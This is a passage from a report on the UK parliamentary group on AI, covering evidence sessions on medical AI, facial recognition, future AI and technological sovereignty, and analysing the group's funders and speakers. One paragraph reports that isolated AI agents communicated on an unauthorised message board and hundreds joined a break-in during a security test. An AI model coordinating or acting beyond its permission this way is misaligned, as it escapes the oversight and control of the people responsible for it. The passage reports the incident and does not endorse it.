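Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, also spoke about health at the horizon-scanning session of 26 January 2026. She said that most AI in the NHS predicts which patients are at risk and leaves staff to decide what to do, but that a high risk does not mean treatment will help. She proposed systems that use a "digital twin", a simulation of the patient and the available care, to compare acting now with acting later. For someone with several long-term conditions, such a system could estimate whether an early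 visit would prevent a hospital admission or just use up scarce staff time. The same method could test the design of a clinical trial before anyone enrols.

She also wanted regulators to monitor medical AI after its release instead of only approving it once. She thought AI that acts for itself could be easier to oversee than a fixed model, because it can simulate its decisions first and record its reasoning. That depends on the simulation being accurate and the recorded reasoning being the real cause of the decision, and she offered no trial results on either. Monitoring is needed either way, since even a fixed model becomes less reliable as patients and treatments change.

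### Face and emotion recognition

The strongest objections to a use of AI came at the online meeting of 8 June 2020, where two speakers argued that accuracy alone does not make a use legitimate. APPG AI's *Face and Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2020) contains the speakers' full statements.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch, asked the meeting to imagine a system that never made a mistake. A government could use it to pick out members of an ethnic minority and subject them to special measures, and its accuracy would make it more effective at this. Even if the purpose were legitimate, such as preventing crime, a democracy would still have to decide whether it justified constant surveillance and a central store of faces.

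Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics argued that errors come from institutions as well as software. A police force that already stops too many Black people will bring the same habits to a new tool and run it on old records and watch lists. In one set of London trials, only 8 of 42 matches were correct. Her remedies were mostly non-technical. She called for action against racial profiling, correction of flawed criminal records, and openness about police contracts with technology firms.

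Better software weakens part of Gangadharan's argument but doesn't affect Spielkamp's. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's system and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the settings the police normally used. The police still use their judgement to decide whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras.

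Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, wanted a ban on live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by. She said it amounts to an identity check on everyone, which the UK does not do with fingerprints or DNA. She had watched four plainclothes officers stop a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform after a false match. She accepted the use of facial recognition to investigate crimes, under rules like those for other forensic evidence.

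Andrew Bud, founder of the identity company iProov, asked Parliament not to confuse face recognition with face verification. Recognition compares a face with many others to find out who someone is, often without the person knowing. Verification compares a face with one trusted image, such as a passport photograph, to check that the person is who they claim to be. The user starts the process, consents to it and benefits from it, for example by logging in to an NHS service.

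Bud's distinction is sound, though he sells verification and had an interest in lighter rules for it. Matt Celuszak, whose company Element Human analyses facial expressions, thought firms would be tempted to move from verification into recognition. He wanted to limit verification to real-time checks on a person's own device, with no stored database. That limit could exclude part of what Bud described, since iProov compares returning users with an image from when they enrolled.

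Nadia Bianchi-Berthouze and Temitayo Olugbade of University College London warned that an emotion label such as "angry" is always someone's interpretation. They said emotion recognition systems should treat their results as guesses and account for culture and context.

The group recommended a legal framework and an oversight body. The framework would cover the quality of training data, audits, the storage of biometric data and openness about where the technology is used, and the body would certify that systems worked. The group also asked for a public debate, as Gangadharan had. But it did not endorse Carlo's proposed ban or say which purposes the law should forbid. Most of its framework therefore concerns whether the technology works properly, which Spielkamp had called the wrong test.

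The secretariat also misreported Spielkamp's research. It wrote in its summary that police forces in several European countries were using live facial recognition, but in his own statement he described software that scans camera footage for suspicious behaviour, such as theft or driving in a bus lane.

Two months after the meeting, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police continued to use the technology under revised policies. In December 2025, more than five years after the group asked for a dedicated legal framework and a regulator, the Home Office opened a consultation on both.

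### The next wave of AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, spoke by video link on 26 January 2026. He had left Meta about a month earlier to run a new company, AMI Labs. He expected the next advance in AI to come from systems that understand the physical world, which his company is trying to build. He told the group that future AI would not simply be a more powerful version of today's language models. He argued that language is relatively easy for AI because it consists of separate symbols, while cameras and sensors produce messy, continuous data.

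LeCun argued that AI assistants will soon choose most of the information people see, and that a few American or Chinese companies should not control them. He wanted other governments to build open models together through federated learning, where each country trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, so the data never leaves the country.

De Caux defined agents as systems, typically built around a language model, that break a goal into steps and carry them out. Industry already uses them under supervision for tasks such as drafting and maintenance support. He wanted firms to require approval for risky actions, keep a way to undo them, and name an operator responsible for each high-impact agent. A new danger is "prompt injection", where an agent follows instructions hidden in a document it reads.

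According to CMS, LeCun said that future systems would not be agentic models, because these are too hard to control. The official brief omits this remark. The first of its five priorities is for the UK to lead the world in deploying agentic AI, which is closer to the evidence De Caux and van der Schaar gave.

Viv Kendon, a quantum physicist at the University of Strathclyde, compared quantum computing with ordinary computing in the 1980s. She saw little evidence that quantum computing would greatly improve AI, though it might speed up training. Taylor recommended synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records without describing real people. It can fill gaps in real data and protect privacy, but models trained on the output of other models may reflect the real world less accurately.

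Parliamentarians also asked whether the UK needed an AI bill, another exchange reported only in the CMS account. LeCun would support a bill to build infrastructure but not one to regulate the technology itself. De Caux preferred rules for each sector, Kendon thought it was too early for a bill, and van der Schaar advised against copying either the United States or the EU. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

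Some of LeCun's other answers are now out of date. He compared worrying about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to worrying about turbojets in 1915, and he said that people mistake fluent language for intelligence. By the end of November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which is hard to explain as mere fluency. His doubts about how well AI handles the physical world may still hold, since mathematics consists of symbols.

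One MP asked whether agents could develop ways of communicating that humans cannot understand. Kendon suggested common standards, and van der Schaar thought it would help that agents come from different companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The case shows that agents can coordinate without permission, but it does not test van der Schaar's point because all the agents came from one company.

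### Dependence on American technology

Susan Oman, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, spoke at the sovereignty session on 18 May 2026. The university's *Dr Susan Oman gives evidence on AI sovereignty* includes extracts from her evidence. No account of the other speakers appears to be public.

Oman argued that the government thinks about sovereignty in terms of the national economy and neglects how people live and work. She said their habits, their knowledge and whom they trust will determine whether they adopt British systems. She therefore wanted the public to have a say in what the country builds, where and for whom. She also said small firms in Sheffield felt shut out when credits under "sovereign" schemes went to companies based in Silicon Valley.

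Her best example was the AI Skills Hub, a government training site that cost £4.1 million. It opened with 595 courses. Skills England, a public body, had checked 14 of them against its benchmarks, all from American providers. About 60% of the courses charged a fee, including some marked as free. Some courses also misdescribed UK intellectual property law. Oman was more tentative about whether sovereignty increases public trust, and spoke only of early "indications".

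In February, the government held that American companies supplied most of the leading models and that Britain should secure access to the best of them. On 4 June, a Commons committee called reliance on a few technology providers an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026). On 8 June, Narayan cited a fund of around £500 million for British AI, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

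On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). In July, the same Commons committee warned that the UK might not be able to rely even on its allies for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

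## Who gives evidence, and who pays for the meetings?

Companies supplied 18 of the 40 speakers at seven of the group's meetings between 2020 and 2026, more than any other kind of organisation. At least eight of the 40 worked for an organisation that was paying for the group's secretariat at the time. The rules allow such payments, and for most years the group has registered who makes them, but its latest register entry doesn't name them.

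### Speakers by type

The table counts each speaker once, by main job. The last column shows how many came from organisations that were listed on the parliamentary register, on the day they spoke, as paying for the secretariat.

| Meeting | Company | University or research institute | Public body | Campaign group or non-profit | Trade or standards body | Total | From registered payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
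| June 2020, face and emotion recognition | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| January 2021, data strategy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| October 2021, national security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| March 2022, National AI Strategy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| January 2025, government | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| October 2025, finance | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| January 2026, horizon scanning | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Payers not named |
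| Total | 18 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40 | At least 8 |

Some placements in the table are debatable. Yann LeCun counts as a company speaker, but APPG AI also lists him as a professor at New York University. Adrian Weller, who appears in APPG AI's brief on the data strategy, worked at the Alan Turing Institute and sat on the board of a government advisory centre. Beam counts as a company, although it is a social enterprise.

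The later panels look more commercial. Companies provided 7 of the 23 sampled speakers from 2020 to 2022 and 11 of the 17 in 2025 and 2026, when no campaign group or non-profit appears. This is only suggestive, because the group has probably held more than 50 meetings, the sample has none from 2023 or 2024, and the subject affects who comes, since a session on finance will attract banks. The only campaign groups in the sample spoke at the June 2020 meeting.

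The two sessions on facial recognition make a fairer comparison because they covered similar subjects. The 2020 panel included Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, who wanted a ban on live facial recognition, and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch. The panel in APPG AI's *National Security* (2021) had a director from the Metropolitan Police, an honorary member of the security industry's trade association and a commercial lawyer, but no campaigner. The secretariat reported that the speakers agreed live facial recognition could contribute to national security if it was safe, transparent and had public support, a view Carlo would have been unlikely to support. The choice of speakers can therefore shape a brief's conclusions regardless of who funds the meetings.

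### The registered payers

Parliament provides APPGs with rooms but no budget. Outside organisations have paid Big Innovation Centre to act as the AI group's secretariat, and the group registers that work as a benefit in kind. The group does not seem to handle money itself, since Parallel Parliament lists no direct financial benefits for it. In the table below, the names up to January 2025 also come from Parallel Parliament, and the later ones come from mySociety's comparisons of the register.

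| Period of the entry | Registered payers |
|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| July 2017 to July 2020 (annual entries) | No names |
| January 2020 to January 2021 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution (BSI), CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger Group, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
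| January 2021 to January 2023 | BSI, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | BSI, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | AMI Limited, BT, Capgemini, CMS, Cognizant, Deloitte, Duolingo, EY, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Osborne Clarke, Santander, Uptitude, WindWorkX; also BSI, Brunel University London, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Innovate UK, Queen Mary University of London |
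| January to October 2026 | No names |

Deloitte appears on every list that names the group's funders. So does CMS, counting Olswang, which merged with it in 2017. Microsoft paid in 2020, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not listed in any year. AMI Limited is a different company from Yann LeCun's AMI Labs.

Fourteen of the 19 payers in 2024–25 were companies or professional firms. The other five were BSI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, two universities and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Some public money has therefore reached the secretariat, though Parliament does not fund it.

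The group valued the secretariat's work at between £90,001 and £91,500 for the year from 21 October 2024, according to mySociety. The register does not give individual amounts, but an equal split among the 19 would have been about £4,800 each. The total is large but not exceptional, since the all-party group on carbon monoxide registered between £127,501 and £129,000 for almost the same year.

The latest entry, in mySociety's comparison for April 2026, lists a benefit worth between £49,501 and £51,000 for the period from 26 January to 20 October, or about £68,000 a year, a quarter less than before. It is also less informative, because it lists Big Innovation Centre as the source without naming any payers behind it. The think tank may be covering the cost itself, or others may still be paying without appearing in the entry.

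Groups can add such names later. mySociety's comparison for June 2026 shows that the Data Centres APPG first registered only a "Secretariat". In May it amended the entry to say that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying a consultancy to do the secretariat's work. The AI group had not changed its entry by 29 June.

### Payers on the advisory board and the panels

In autumn 2024 the advisory board almost exactly matched the list of payers. APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows a board of 20, with one member from each of the 19 registered payers and one from Onfido, an identity-verification company that was not a registered payer. This suggests that board seats were linked to payment, although the secretariat presents the board as a source of expert advice from many sectors and does not mention a fee.

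Six of the 19 had left by June 2026, among them Innovate UK, Osborne Clarke and Duolingo. The seven newcomers listed in APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include Meta, the University of Sheffield and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Because the register lists no names, outsiders can't tell whether the newcomers pay.

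Funders have also spoken at meetings since the first year. The next table covers the meetings in the sample, plus two from 2017 and the extra event on privacy in 2025.

| Speaker | Meeting | The organisation's status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Gringras, CMS | June 2017 | Registered payer, as Olswang |
| Stewart Room, PwC | June 2017 | Registered payer |
| John Hawksworth, PwC | October 2017 | Registered payer |
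| Shamus Rae, KPMG | October 2017 | Registered payer |
| Del Alibocus, Capita | January 2021 | Registered payer |
| John Buyers, Osborne Clarke | October 2021 | Registered payer |
| Lucy Holmes, Omni Telemetry | October 2021 | Listed supporter; registered only for the year to January 2021 |
| Scott Steedman, BSI | March 2022 | Registered payer |
| Sara El-Hanfy, Innovate UK | March 2022 | Listed supporter; registered only from October 2024 |
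| Jon Atkin, Favom | January 2025 | Registered payer |
| Morgan Rees, Capgemini | January 2025 | Registered payer |
| David Fearne, Cognizant | January 2025 | Registered payer |
| Lewis Keating, Deloitte | May or June 2025 | Registered payer |
| Tamara Quinn, Osborne Clarke | May or June 2025 | Registered payer |
| Amit Kumar, Santander | May or June 2025 | Registered payer |
| Apoorv Kashyap, Santander | October 2025 | Registered payer, on the last day of the entry |
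| Peeyush Aggarwal, Deloitte | October 2025 | Registered payer, on the last day of the entry |
| Mark Taylor, Osborne Clarke | January 2026 | Registered payer until October 2025 |

The overlap between payers and evidence givers was greatest at the privacy event, where three of the four evidence givers listed by APPG AI came from payers. The fourth was Jonny Hoyle of North Yorkshire Council. Two more speakers at the finance session came from GenAirate Technologies, according to APPG AI's *AI in Finance & Insurance* (2025). The register does not list GenAirate as a payer, but the company's founder appears on an undated list of the advisory board.

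A supporter named in a brief may not appear on the register as a payer. APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) thanks Innovate UK, Brunel, EY and Rialto, but none of them is in that year's register entry. They may have joined after the group made the entry, or their support may have been too small to need registering.

The table omits Peter Waggett, who spoke in October 2021, because his link to BSI is looser. He chaired a BSI committee on biometrics, but most BSI committee members are outside experts, so he may not have been on its staff.

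An invitation to speak can also come before any payment. Edward Fu of Duolingo gave evidence on education in September 2023, more than a year before Duolingo first appears on the register. Firms like Deloitte and Santander also know a good deal about AI in finance, and a panel on that subject would be odd without a bank.

The recommendations have not simply followed the payers' evidence either. The secretariat came up with the 2017 data charter itself, rather than taking the idea from CMS or PwC. Favom supported the procurement reform that the group backed in January 2025, but so did Beam, which was not a payer.

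No source alleges that any of these organisations bought a place on a panel. The briefs from 2020 to 2022 have a page of sponsors near the front, but the list of speakers does not show which speakers work for a sponsor, so readers have to compare the two themselves.

### The argument over outside money

In reports in 2022 and 2023, the Commons Committee on Standards warned that companies and foreign governments could use APPGs to gain access to parliamentarians and influence them. It also thought many groups did useful work, and it did not propose ending outside secretariats altogether.

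The Commons approved tighter rules in July 2023, and groups had until the end of March 2024 to comply. According to *The inside track September 2023* (2023), a newsletter from NCVO, the national body for charities, groups must now publish annual reports and statements of income and expenditure, and may not have a secretariat that a foreign government provides or funds. A written answer from October 2024, reproduced in Street Guide's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2024), confirmed that they must also publish a list of their members, including any from outside Parliament, or supply one on request if they have no website.

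mySociety's *More than 90% of APPGs have disappeared* (2024) explains that an MP may now be an officer of no more than six groups. The number of registered groups fell from more than 800 in March 2024 to about 450 in April, then rose to 553 by the end of May.

The limit of four officers had the clearest effect on the AI group, removing most of its vice-chairs. The ban on foreign government funding made no difference, since no foreign government has ever been registered as paying for the group. Companies may still pay for a secretariat. The rules are meant to show the public who pays, but they do not show how much each organisation gave or what it expected in return.

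Big Innovation Centre states on its web page about the group that it and its APPGs "have always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines", but it does not specify which guidelines. It publishes the briefs and the names of board members, so outsiders can check much of the overlap.

The June 2020 meeting is better evidence of independence than this assurance. APPG AI's brief lists 15 supporters, and none of the seven speakers came from them. The secretariat also cited Microsoft, then a supporter, as a prominent example of a company criticised internationally, in its case for AI research with a Chinese university run by the military.

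The worry persists because of how the secretariat markets the group. On the same web page, it invites "industry partners" to express an interest and promises participants "a unique opportunity to impact" business models and regulation. APPG AI makes a similar offer in an older membership leaflet. Associates hear about events before the public does, and outside organisations can become partners in receptions, often held on the terrace of the Houses of Parliament, for about 200 senior guests.

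Some members value their connection to the group. The University of Sheffield announced in *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board* that James Marshall had joined the group's advisory board and that he and four colleagues would give evidence to Parliament. Susan Oman, also of Sheffield, spoke to the group in May 2026.

A university or company can have good reasons to want its experts heard, and the rules let it help pay for the forum where they give evidence. The safeguard is that the public can find out who has paid, so the lack of names in the 2026 entry matters.
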